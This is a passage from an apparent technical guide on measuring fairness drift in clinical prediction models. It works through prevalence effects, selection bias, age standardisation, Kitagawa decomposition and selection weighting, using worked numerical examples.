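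Their example is a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another report, from the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. At that prevalence, the positive predictive value is 78% with the first report's figures and 50% with the second's. Using the correct prevalence does not give the right predictive value if the sensitivity and specificity come from the wrong kind of patient.

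The effect also appears in real data. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed sensitivity or specificity varying significantly with prevalence. An analyst should therefore ask why prevalence has changed before relying on error rates. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, suggest updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of a change in prevalence alone. That example is doubtful, because broader criteria usually bring in milder cases. A better example would be a new source of infection that makes people ill in the same way as before.

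### Prognosis and diagnosis

Which measures stay stable also depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes them. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) distinguishes prognosis, such as predicting a heart attack from age and cholesterol, from diagnosis, such as detecting a present one from chest pain and an ECG.

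In prognosis, a different mix of patients changes the distribution of predictors but not the risk for a person with given predictors. A well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its sensitivity, specificity and AUC can change. In diagnosis, a different mix changes the prevalence of the disease but not the signs it produces, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same while calibration changes.

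To test this, van Amsterdam compared the original AUCs of 342 cardiovascular models with those from 1,170 later validations. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data lacked the calibration figures needed to test the other half of the prediction. Many real models also use both causes and effects of a disease as predictors, and neither guarantee applies to them.

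The three Veterans Affairs models are prognostic. If they had been well calibrated for every kind of patient, a change in the mix of recorded patient characteristics alone would not have made them miscalibrated. The readmission model still needed six recalibrations. Something else may have changed, such as treatment, unrecorded patient characteristics, or the share of readmissions that reached the VA's data.

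The theory also implies that if calibration and AUC both stay the same during monitoring, the later patients probably differ little from the earlier ones, so the model has not had a demanding test. If one stays the same while the other changes, that is better evidence that the model can cope with different patients.

### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues use the same distinction to describe how groups differ at a single point in time. None of their four basic causal graphs has an arrow from group membership to the predictors or the outcome. Where the groups differ, a double-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured factor, such as living conditions, that is distributed differently between them. "Shift" in the graphs' names means a difference between groups, not a change over time.

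| Graph | Causal direction | What differs between groups | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Predictors cause outcome | The mix of predictors | Risk for given predictors |
| Outcome shift | Predictors cause outcome | Risk for given predictors | The mix of predictors |
| Label shift | Outcome causes predictors | Prevalence | Predictors among the ill, and among the healthy |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes predictors | Predictors among people with the same outcome | Prevalence |

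They then consider an optimal model, which gives each person the true risk for someone with those inputs. No model using the same inputs can predict better, but none of the four graphs guarantees that the optimal model will perform equally well in both groups.

An example of covariate shift shows why. Suppose each patient has a risk of either 5% or 60%, and the model flags anyone with a risk above 50%. Low-risk patients make up 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

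| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The model gives every patient the correct risk and treats patients of the same kind identically. It is less accurate for B because B has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, and retraining cannot change that. Its sensitivity is also higher in B because a larger share of B's cases are high-risk patients.

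An optimal model that takes the group as an input is calibrated in each group under all four graphs. Without that input, it is calibrated in each group only under covariate shift. Equal error rates are guaranteed only under label shift, and only if the model does not use the group. An optimal model that does use it predicts a higher risk for people from the group with more disease, given the same symptoms, so a single threshold produces unequal error rates.

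Forcing equal error rates on a model can damage its calibration. In a test on census data about income, Parikh and colleagues reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08 by making the model's internal representations similar across groups for people with the same outcome. But the difference between the groups' average errors in predicted risk grew from 2 to 15 percentage points.

### Training on selected records

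These results assume that the data represent everyone. Pfohl and colleagues also examine how an optimal model trained only on selected people performs on the whole population, which depends on what affects selection. The table covers models that use both the predictors and the group. "Equal calibration" means that people with the same score have the same true risk in both groups, even if the score is too high or too low.

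| Selection depends on | Calibration in each group | Equal calibration across groups | Equal error rates | Same average accuracy as in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Group | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Within each group only |
| Outcome | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome and group | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
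| Outcome and predictors | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The calibration columns follow from the odds formula used for recorded prevalence. For people with given predictors in a given group:

learned odds = true odds × (chance of selection with the outcome) / (chance of selection without it)

If selection depends only on predictors or group, the last fraction is 1 and the model learns the true risks. If selection depends only on the outcome, the fraction is the same for everyone, so all the scores are wrong in the same way. If it depends on outcome and group together, the fraction differs between groups, so people from different groups with the same score can have different true risks.

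Pfohl and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with one predictor and two groups, which differed in both the predictor and the risk associated with it. They trained models on 50,000 selected people and tested them on 20,000 people from the full population. In the first version, people with the outcome had an 80% chance of selection and everyone else had a 40% chance. This doubles the learned odds, so a person with a true risk of 20% should get a score of about 33% in either group. In the second version, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of selection, while people with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. A person with a true risk of 20% should then get a score of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. In the third version, selection depended on the predictor. The calibration curves matched the theory in all three.

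Pfohl and colleagues list equal error rates as guaranteed under label shift if the model does not use group membership and selection does not depend on it. The condition on selection seems unnecessary. Under label shift, the predictors have the same distribution among ill people in both groups, and the same is true among healthy people. Any model that uses only the predictors therefore has equal error rates across the groups in the full population, whatever records it was trained on.

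### Measuring a model on selected records

A monitor usually has a different problem, because the model already exists and only the measurements come from selected people. In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) give the condition for measured error rates to be correct: among people with the same outcome and group, the model's prediction must be unrelated to whether a person is in the data. Loan records usually fail this test, because lenders approved past applicants using much the same information as the model.

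Extending this reasoning to other measures gives the following results for a fixed model, taking each group separately:

| Selection depends on | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Calibration | Flag rate, predictive value and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Outcome, or outcome and group | Correct | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Predictors, or predictors and group | Can be wrong | Correct if the model gives the true risk for all predictors | Can be wrong |
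| Outcome and predictors | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

Selection that depends on outcome and group removes every guarantee for a newly trained model, but it doesn't change the measured error rates of an existing model. This happened in the recorded groups A and B, where sensitivity stayed at 80%. The clinic belongs in the last row because diagnosis depended on both having the disease and its severity, and severity affects the model's predictions.

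Adjusting a model to look fair on selected records can make it unfair. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) simulated 100,000 loan applicants and set a threshold for each group so that creditworthy people in both had the same chance of approval. When they used only past borrowers, the disadvantaged group's threshold was always higher than it should have been for all applicants. They call the remaining disparity residual unfairness. It can arise if lenders screened one group more harshly, so that its approved members have unusually good scores. Similarly, if an analyst raised B's threshold to remove the 13-point gap in measured sensitivity in the clinic's first year, the model would miss a larger share of B's cases than A's, because true sensitivity was already equal.

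The main measure should depend on the decision the model informs, and prevalence should be reported beside it for each group and period. The formulas can then show how much of a change prevalence could explain. If group B's flag rate rises from 17% to 24% while recorded prevalence goes from 10% to 20%, the rise in prevalence can explain the whole increase with error rates held at their earlier values. A rise to 30% would leave 6 points unexplained. A match between the predicted and observed flag rates does not prove that prevalence was the cause, because changes in sensitivity and false positive rate can offset each other.

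### Limits of the theory

The calibration guarantees apply to optimal models. Real models learn from limited data and often fit small groups badly, so a gap that could appear even with an optimal model may still come from a poor one. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that even their weighted comparison, which gives groups the same mix of a chosen characteristic, can fail to distinguish poor fit from real differences between groups.

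The analyst also has to assume the causal graph. Records can provide evidence against some graphs. For example, covariate shift implies that the group adds no information about the outcome once the predictors are known, which the analyst can test. But selection can create or hide associations, so tests on selected records can mislead unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

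A stable measure is not necessarily a good measure of fairness. A model that flags nobody has a sensitivity of zero in every group, so the gap between groups never changes. Equal sensitivity can also hide a serious difference in who is missed. Suppose a model misses 300 of 1,000 cases in each group, but all the missed cases are mild in group A and severe in group B. The sensitivity gap could stay at zero for years while the model misses the people in group B who most need treatment.

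## Standardising the groups to a common population

A population's overall death rate depends on its mix of ages, much as the sensitivity measured in the clinic depended on the mix of severe and mild cases. Statisticians have corrected for this since the 1840s. In New Zealand between 1996 and 2000, Māori had an overall death rate of 490 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 762 for everyone else. Yet Māori had the higher death rate in every age group, and their overall rate was lower only because their population was much younger.

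Standardisation recalculates each group's average as if all the groups had the same mix of ages, or of some other characteristic. It can reveal a difference that is not visible in the overall figures, as in New Zealand, or remove one that is due only to differences in the mix.

### Direct standardisation

The analyst divides each group into strata, such as age bands, and calculates the rate in every stratum. The next step is to choose a standard population and find the share of it that falls in each stratum. These shares are the weights for both groups:

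standardised rate in group g = Σ w_k × r_gk

Here r_gk is the rate in stratum k of group g, w_k is the share of the standard population in that stratum, and Σ is the sum over all strata. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the rate a group would have if it kept its own age-specific rates but had the standard population's age mix.

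Since both groups get the same weights, the gap between them is a weighted average of the gaps within strata:

standardised gap = Σ w_k × (r_Bk − r_Ak)

The standardised gap between two groups always lies between the smallest and largest gaps found within the strata. If group B does worse than group A in every stratum, it does worse under any standard population, but the choice of population can still affect how much worse.

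*Age standardisation* (Robson, Purdie and colleagues, 2007) applied three standards to the New Zealand deaths: the Māori population, a "world" population that the Japanese researcher Mitsuo Segi had derived from 46 countries around 1950, and a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of the world's average age mix for 2000–2025. The differences and the shares of older people in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

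| Standard population | Share aged 65 or over | Māori deaths per 100,000 | Non-Māori deaths per 100,000 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 3.1% | 490 | 219 | 2.24 | 271 |
| Segi's world population | 7.0% | 877 | 418 | 2.10 | 459 |
| WHO world population | 8.2% | 1,013 | 502 | 2.02 | 511 |

The ratio falls as the standard gets older because the two death rates are proportionally closest in old age. Among people aged 65 and over, the Māori rate was 1.38 times the non-Māori rate, compared with 2.83 times at ages 45–64. But the difference between the death rates nearly doubles as the standard gets older, because death rates are much higher in old age and even a modest ratio there means many extra deaths. Someone who wanted the disparity to look small could choose the oldest standard and report the ratio, or the youngest and report the difference.

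The choice of standard also changed some conclusions about particular causes of death. For mental and behavioural disorders, the ratio was 1.48 with the Māori standard and 1.06 with the WHO standard, and only the higher ratio was statistically significant. Deaths from external causes, such as accidents and suicide, ranked third among Māori with the Māori standard and fifth with either of the other standards.

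### Choosing the standard

Robson and colleagues regard the standard as a political choice. They argue that using the WHO population gives priority to the majority's experience, because its age structure is closer to that of non-Māori. They suggest developing an international standard for indigenous peoples. The Māori standard also gave the narrowest confidence intervals for Māori rates, because it put most weight on the ages with many Māori. In a fairness audit, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the smaller group, so that group's own mix is often a sensible standard.

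Changing the standard population partway through a series can look like progress. Robson and colleagues cite American figures for 1995, when the death rate of Black Americans was 1.6 times that of White Americans with a standard from 1940 and 1.4 times with a standard from 2000. Changing the standard removed a third of the excess, though the deaths were the same. The choice of standard can also affect trends. The American death rate fell by 12.6% between 1979 and 1995 with the 1940 standard, but by only 9.2% with the 2000 standard.

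When the WHO replaced Segi's population with a new standard, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which compiles data from cancer registries around the world, compared the two standards using data on four common cancers from 1970 to 1994. It found no statistically significant difference in the relative risks between populations, and in 2002 it concluded that switching was not worth the delays, extra work and possible misinterpretation. Katanoda and colleagues, who include the lead researcher on that analysis, now think it would be worth repeating with recent data, because the earlier analysis did not cover whether the standard affects which cancers rank highest, and modern software has made recalculation easier.

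Changing the standard population can change rankings. When South Korea's cancer registry replaced its 2000 standard with one from 2020, the region with the highest breast cancer rate dropped to 12th and another rose from third to first. Wyper, Grant and colleagues (2020) found in *How do world and European standard populations impact burden of disease studies?* that Scotland's total burden of disease was 26% lower with a world standard than with a European one. With the world standard, back and neck pain also overtook heart disease as the leading cause. They recommend the European standard, which resembles Scotland's population, for setting priorities within the country, but accept a world standard for international comparisons.

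The choice of standard can still matter to a fairness analyst, because the cancer agency's experience concerned four diseases and ratios that happened to be insensitive to it. The analyst can check by comparing the gap between groups across strata. If the gap is about the same in every stratum, the standard hardly affects it. The standard hardly affects drift if the gap changes by the same number of points in every stratum.

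If rates move differently across strata, no single figure is adequate. Katanoda and colleagues give the example of colorectal cancer deaths among American men aged 30 and over. The standardised rate was still falling in 2023, though more slowly than before. But the rate had been rising since 2005 at ages 30–54 and since 2019 at ages 55–64, and was still falling among older men.

### Indirect standardisation

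Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate for every stratum of every group. If a hospital has treated only five patients of some kind and none has died, its rate for them is zero, which is not a believable estimate. Indirect standardisation avoids the problem by taking the stratum rates from a large reference population and applying them to the hospital's own patients. This gives the number of deaths to expect if those patients had died at the reference rates. The result is a ratio:

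standardised mortality ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths

A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. However, two hospitals' ratios are not always comparable, because each uses that hospital's own mix of patients as weights. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with reference rates of 6% and 2%.

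| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Observed deaths | 30 + 160 = 190 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
| Expected deaths | 60 + 80 = 140 | 240 + 20 = 260 |
| Observed / expected | 1.357 | 0.615 |

Any given patient has the same chance of dying in either hospital, but hospital A looks more than twice as dangerous as hospital B. This is because both hospitals do better than the reference with urgent patients and worse with non-urgent ones, and B has more urgent patients. Direct standardisation would give the two hospitals equal results.

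In 1934, the statistician Udny Yule considered the indirect method "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations", meaning one population against the reference (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021, *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*). Comparing two hospitals' ratios is safe if each hospital's death rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates. If a hospital's rate is 1.2 times the reference in every stratum, its ratio is 1.2 whatever its mix of patients. Without a condition like this, the method can rank a hospital as worse than another that has equal or higher death rates for every kind of patient.

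In practice the error may be small. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average mix of urgent and non-urgent patients. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital gained or lost a classification of significantly better or worse than expected. But they tested the effect of only one characteristic, and hospitals are probably more alike in their share of urgent patients than demographic groups are in age or income.

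Fairness analysts often use indirect standardisation without calling it that. A common calibration check divides the number of outcomes in a group by the sum of the model's predicted risks, which is a ratio of observed to expected events with the model as the reference. Suppose A and B in the table are groups of patients, and the model predicts a 6% risk for urgent patients and 2% for the others. The model makes the same errors for the same kinds of patient in both groups, yet it appears to underestimate risk in A and overestimate it in B. The ratios are correct for each group as a whole, but they do not show that the model treats similar patients differently. Checking calibration separately for urgent and non-urgent patients would show that the errors are the same in both groups.

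### Standardising a model's sensitivity

Direct standardisation works the same way for a model's performance as for death rates. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for young people and 60% for old people in group A, and 70% and 60% in group B. A hospital tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups.

| Standard population | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% young | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68% | −8 points |
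| 20% young | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62% | −2 points |

The model fails if the standard population is mostly young and passes if it is mostly old. The gap is −10 points among the young and zero among the old, so the standardised gap is −10 points times the share of young people in the standard, and the verdict changes when that share crosses one half. A tolerance outside the range of the stratum gaps would give the same verdict under any standard. When the tolerance is inside that range, as here, the analyst should report the gap for each age group and explain why the chosen standard suits the decision being made. The hospital might well decide that a 10-point gap among young patients needs fixing however few of them there are.

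If the hospital replaced the young standard with the old one between two reports, the gap would appear to shrink by 6 points. To avoid this, the analyst has to keep the standard fixed or recalculate the earlier results. The Korean registry reprocessed more than 20 years of cancer data when it changed its standard. It still publishes rates with Segi's standard for international comparisons.

The standard population must also match the people over whom the measure is calculated. Sensitivity is an average over people who have the disease, so its weights should come from their age mix. A city's census would give too much weight to the young if the disease mainly affects the old. The weights for the false positive rate should come from the age mix of people without the disease, and those for positive predictive value from the age mix of people whom the model flags.

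In the clinic where only the diagnoses changed, measured sensitivity in group B fell from 83% to 72% because doctors began to diagnose more mild cases. With a standard that is half severe and half mild, B's sensitivity in both years is:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

Group A also has 70% in both years, so the gap and the drift are zero. A standard population with a different mix of severity would change the 70% but not the gap, because the model performs equally well for both groups at each level of severity.

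This correction relies on the assumption that diagnosed and undiagnosed patients of the same severity are alike. It also makes the estimate less precise. In year one, doctors diagnosed only 100 mild cases in group B, but standardisation gives those cases half the total weight. This raises the standard error of B's sensitivity from 1.5 to about 2.6 points. If doctors had diagnosed no mild cases, it would be impossible to calculate B's standardised sensitivity.

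### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to split a difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within strata. She compared groups, but the same arithmetic works for one group at two times:

change in the overall rate = Σ (average of old and new rates) × (change in share) + Σ (average of old and new shares) × (change in rate)

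The first sum is the mix part and the second is the within-stratum part. In the clinic, the share of severe cases among group B's diagnosed patients fell by 27.8 points and the share of mild cases rose by the same amount. The mix part is therefore 0.9 × (−27.8) + 0.5 × 27.8 = −11.1 points, which accounts for the whole change.

Suppose the model also got worse in year two and caught only 40% of group B's mild cases. It would then flag 450 + 160 = 610 of the 900 diagnosed patients, for a measured sensitivity of 67.8%, down 15.6 points from year one. How much of this drop is attributed to the change in mix depends on the weights.

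| Weights | Mix part | Within-stratum part |
|---|---|---|
| Old rates for the mix, new shares for the rates | −11.1 points | −4.4 points |
| New rates for the mix, old shares for the rates | −13.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Averages, as in Kitagawa's formula | −12.5 points | −3.1 points |

Each of the three rows adds up to the same total, apart from rounding. Kitagawa also offered a version with a separate interaction term, which here would give −11.1 points for the mix, −1.7 for the model and −2.8 for the interaction.

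Across all of group B's cases, half of which are mild, an analyst would find a 5-point fall for the model. None of these figures matches that fall, because the clinic has diagnosed relatively few mild cases and the decomposition therefore gives them too little weight. To find the deterioration for everyone with the disease, the analyst has to standardise both years to the true mix of cases rather than only decompose the recorded change.

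To decompose fairness drift, the analyst splits the change in each group into parts and subtracts group A's parts from group B's. Nothing changed in group A, so the parts of the drift are the same as group B's.

Economists use a similar method named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who published it separately in 1973 to study wage differences. It fits a regression in each group, so it can handle continuous characteristics such as years of experience. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are all categorical, and the analyst fits ordinary linear regressions and uses the same averaged weights in both. They also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and shares, not individual records. Hospitals could therefore use it to investigate drift together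 without exchanging patients' records.

With several characteristics, the choice of weights can change the sign of the parts as well as their size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. Differences in the patients' condition on arrival added 2.1 points to men's death rate when women were the reference group, but lowered it by 0.7 points when men were. The second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

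Such reversals were common across 139 subsets of the data. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Only 2 flips with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many could be noise. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results with each group as the reference. Averaging the results, as Kitagawa's formula does, would hide the fact that they have opposite signs.

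### Decomposing a drop in performance with many variables

Strata become impractical when patients differ in dozens of ways, and some kinds of patient may appear only before or only after the change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the old and new data on a "shared" population, made up mostly of the kinds of people common in both. The method works as follows:

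1. Train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using the characteristics but not the outcomes.
2. Weight each old record by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new record by the probability that it is old, adjusting if one dataset is larger. Records that clearly belong to one period get little weight.
3. Calculate the model's average error in the old data, in the weighted old data, in the weighted new data and in the new data.

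The three steps between these four averages add up to the total change. The first step, from the old data to the weighted old data, measures the effect of moving towards people common in both periods. The second, from the weighted old data to the weighted new data, measures how much the error has changed for similar people, and corresponds to Kitagawa's within-stratum part. The third, from the weighted new data to the new data, measures the effect of people common only in the new data.

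In one test, a model trained to predict employment from census data in West Virginia was applied in Maryland, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The three steps accounted for 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points of the fall, so most of it came from similar people having different chances of being employed in the two states.

Cai and colleagues created this result by withholding data on education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change "for similar people" can therefore be a change in the mix of people that the data do not record.

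In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and then made predictions for everyone. The last step accounted for 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost, which correctly pointed to people missing from the training data. The size of each step can suggest whether to reweight the existing data, collect more data or look for a missing variable.

The method compares only two populations at a time, and they must overlap. It works only for measures that are averages over individuals, which include sensitivity if the analyst uses only people with the disease, but not AUC. For fairness drift, an analyst who applies the method to each group separately will get a different shared population for each. The steps for similar people may then concern mostly young patients in group A and mostly old ones in group B. Subtracting one group's step from the other's would bring back the problem that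 standardisation is meant to solve.

An average can also hide a serious decline among a few patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues first search for any subgroup with an unacceptably large drop in performance. If they find one, they test whether changes in particular variables can explain the drop.

### Comparing a group with similar people

Pfohl and colleagues use weights to examine a gap at one time. They compare the model's performance in a group with its performance in the whole population, after reweighting the population to match the group on a chosen characteristic V:

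T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to the group. If T is zero, the group's mix of V can explain why its performance differs from the average.

In the earlier example of patients with a risk of either 5% or 60%, accuracy was 77.5% in group B, where half the patients were high-risk. Reweighting the whole population so that half the patients are high-risk also gives 77.5%, so T is zero and the mix of risk explains B's result.

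These weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1, whereas dividing by a small probability can produce enormous weights. However, the comparison population includes the group itself. A group that makes up most of the population is compared largely with itself, so T will be small even if the model treats it very differently from others. The same happens to a small group if hardly anyone outside it has similar values of V. A T near zero is informative only when other groups contain enough comparable people.

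Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on census data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups with the whole population. One model predicted whether workers earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. Recorded characteristics such as age and education explained more of the differences in performance for income than for insurance, where they generally did not explain the differences. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly all groups. This suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having public insurance, depending on their group.

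The characteristics in the income model included occupation, education and weekly working hours. Groups may differ in these partly because of unequal access to education or well-paid jobs, so a gap that they "explain" could still result from injustice.

### Whether adjustment hides the injustice

The same objection applies to adjusting for severity or income. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases among better-off patients but 50% among poor patients, whose medical records are thinner. One in five members of group A is poor, compared with three in five of group B. Sensitivity is then 74% in A and 62% in B. Standardising by income removes the whole 12-point gap, but the model still misses 120 more of every 1,000 cases in B than in A. If discrimination is one reason that more people in B are poor, the adjustment removes part of what the analyst set out to measure.

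Comparing groups without adjustment can also mislead. Without age adjustment, the New Zealand figures make Māori look healthier than everyone else. Robson and colleagues consider age adjustment necessary, but they also argue that action should address unequal access to health care and to the social and economic conditions for health, rather than the age mix.

One reply to the objection is that explaining a gap does not excuse it. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives conditions under which the explained part can be interpreted as the effect of an intervention that changes the distribution of the explanatory variables. On this reading, the 12 points are what the hospital could gain by giving both groups the same mix of incomes. A hospital cannot do that, but it can improve poor patients' records. The adjusted gap of zero shows that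 a separate correction for group B would miss the cause. Even this conclusion requires assumptions about causes, because the decomposition is only arithmetic, as *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* notes about its own use of Kitagawa's method.

The unexplained part doesn't directly measure injustice either, although Oaxaca's 1973 study interpreted it as the effect of discrimination against women at work. It can include the effect of anything the data leave out, such as education in the employment model. And if the analyst adjusts for occupation, the effect of discrimination that keeps women out of well-paid occupations is counted in the explained part.

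Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary results for each group, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose which characteristics to adjust for. They leave open the moral question of which differences a fair model should preserve, which seems right because no statistical test can answer it. An engineer looking for a fault in the model needs the adjusted gap, while a health authority that wants to know whose illnesses go undetected needs the unadjusted one. Publishing only the adjusted gap would mislead readers who took it to describe what patients experience.

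An analyst can correct for missing diagnoses without giving both groups the same mix of severe and mild cases. In the earlier variant of the clinic, late treatment left 70% of group B's cases severe. If doctors diagnosed only some of the mild ones, the analyst can weight B's severe and mild cases 70:30 and A's 50:50, so that each result describes all the cases in that group, diagnosed or not. This removes the distortion from missing diagnoses but keeps the real difference in severity, which a common standard would erase. The 70:30 split has to come from a source other than the clinic's diagnoses.

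## Reweighting a selected baseline and bounding what remains unknown

To standardise group B's results, the clinic needed to know what share of the group's cases are mild, which it could not learn from its own diagnoses. Selection weights rely on a related quantity, the chance that a person of a given kind appears in the data. If one in five people of that kind appears, each person who does is counted five times. Weights can adjust for dozens of recorded characteristics at once, but not for unrecorded ones.

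### Building the weights

A person's selection weight is the inverse of their chance of being observed:

weight = 1 / P(observed | characteristics)

In the clinic's first year, doctors diagnosed all 500 of group B's severe cases and 100 of its 500 mild ones. The chance of diagnosis was 1 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, so their weights are 1 and 5.

| Group B, year one | Diagnosed | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted cases that the model flagged |
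|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 1 | 500 | 450 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 500 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| Total | 600 | | 1,000 | 700 |

Weighted sensitivity is 700/1,000, or 70%, which is the true value. The unweighted figure was 83%.

With real data, the work goes as follows:

1. Find a list or sample of everyone who could have been observed. If patients attended but doctors tested only some of them, the hospital's own register will do. If people never attended, the analyst needs a census, survey or registry that covers them.
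2. Fit a model that predicts who was observed, using characteristics recorded in both sources.
3. Give each observed person the inverse of their predicted chance as a weight.
4. Check that the weighted records match the full list on those characteristics, separately for each group.
5. Recalculate the performance measure with the weights.

The clinic's 0.2 is the chance that a person with the disease is diagnosed, so calculating it requires someone outside the clinic to count the cases. The chance of being tested is easier to obtain because a register shows who had a test. It can replace the chance of diagnosis if the test is accurate and doctors test sick and healthy people with the same recorded characteristics equally often.

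Each period needs its own weights. In year two, doctors diagnosed 400 of the 500 mild cases, so the correct weight drops to 1.25. An analyst who kept the old weight of 5 would get a sensitivity of 58% and wrongly report a 12-point fall.

Weighting works only if every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being observed, a condition called positivity. If doctors had diagnosed no mild cases in group B, the weight for those cases would be 1/0, which is undefined, and there would be no records to apply it to.

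A very small chance of diagnosis also causes trouble. If doctors had diagnosed 5 of the 500 mild cases, each would have a weight of 100, and group B's sensitivity would rise by 10 points if the model flagged just one more of them. Analysts often cap large weights to prevent this, but this brings back some of the bias. In the original example, a cap of 3 would give a sensitivity of 75%.

A standard formula for the information left after weighting is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. For group B in year one it gives 1,000²/3,000, so the 600 diagnosed cases provide about as much information as a random sample of 333.

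### Weights that miss the reason for selection

The 70% figure holds only if diagnosed mild cases are like undiagnosed ones. Suppose instead that doctors see the model's flags and test flagged patients more readily, so that they diagnose 30% of the mild cases the model flags and 10% of those it misses. That is 75 of 250 flagged cases and 25 of 250 missed cases, which gives the same total of 100 diagnosed mild cases as before.

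The overall chance of diagnosis for a mild case is still 0.2, so the analyst keeps the weight of 5. Weighted sensitivity is now (450 + 75 × 5)/1,000, or 82.5%. This is closer to the true 70% than the unweighted 87.5%, but still far off. The weighted data would also pass the check in step 4, because they contain the correct 500 severe and 500 mild cases.

Weights of 1/0.3 for flagged mild cases and 1/0.1 for the others would restore the 70%. But the clinic could calculate these weights only if it knew how many undiagnosed cases the model had flagged, which is what it was trying to find out. If doctors started following the flags only after the reference period, sensitivity would appear to rise by 12.5 points even in carefully weighted data, although the model had not changed.

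### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank, a research database of middle-aged and older volunteers, shows what weighting can do on a large scale. It invited 9.2 million people who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 of the volunteers with 687,491 people of eligible age and area from the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate.

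They predicted participation from characteristics recorded in both sources, including age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing, number of cars and self-reported health. Including all pairwise combinations, there were 4,820 candidate predictors, and they used a statistical procedure to select the useful ones.

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
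| In poor health, by their own report | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

Volunteering had distorted relationships between characteristics as well as averages. Volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger volunteers to report poor health, whereas in the census the older group was, as expected, more likely to. All 21 relationships that van Alten and colleagues examined differed between the volunteers and the census. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias for yes-or-no characteristics and 78% for the others.

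The 87% overstates how well the weights work, because the researchers tested them on the same characteristics they had used to build them. When they rebuilt the weights without either characteristic in the relationship being tested, the figure was about 69%. That is a better guide for quantities the census does not record, such as a model's sensitivity. The weights may still do worse for sensitivity, because traits the census does not measure, such as personality, may affect who volunteers.

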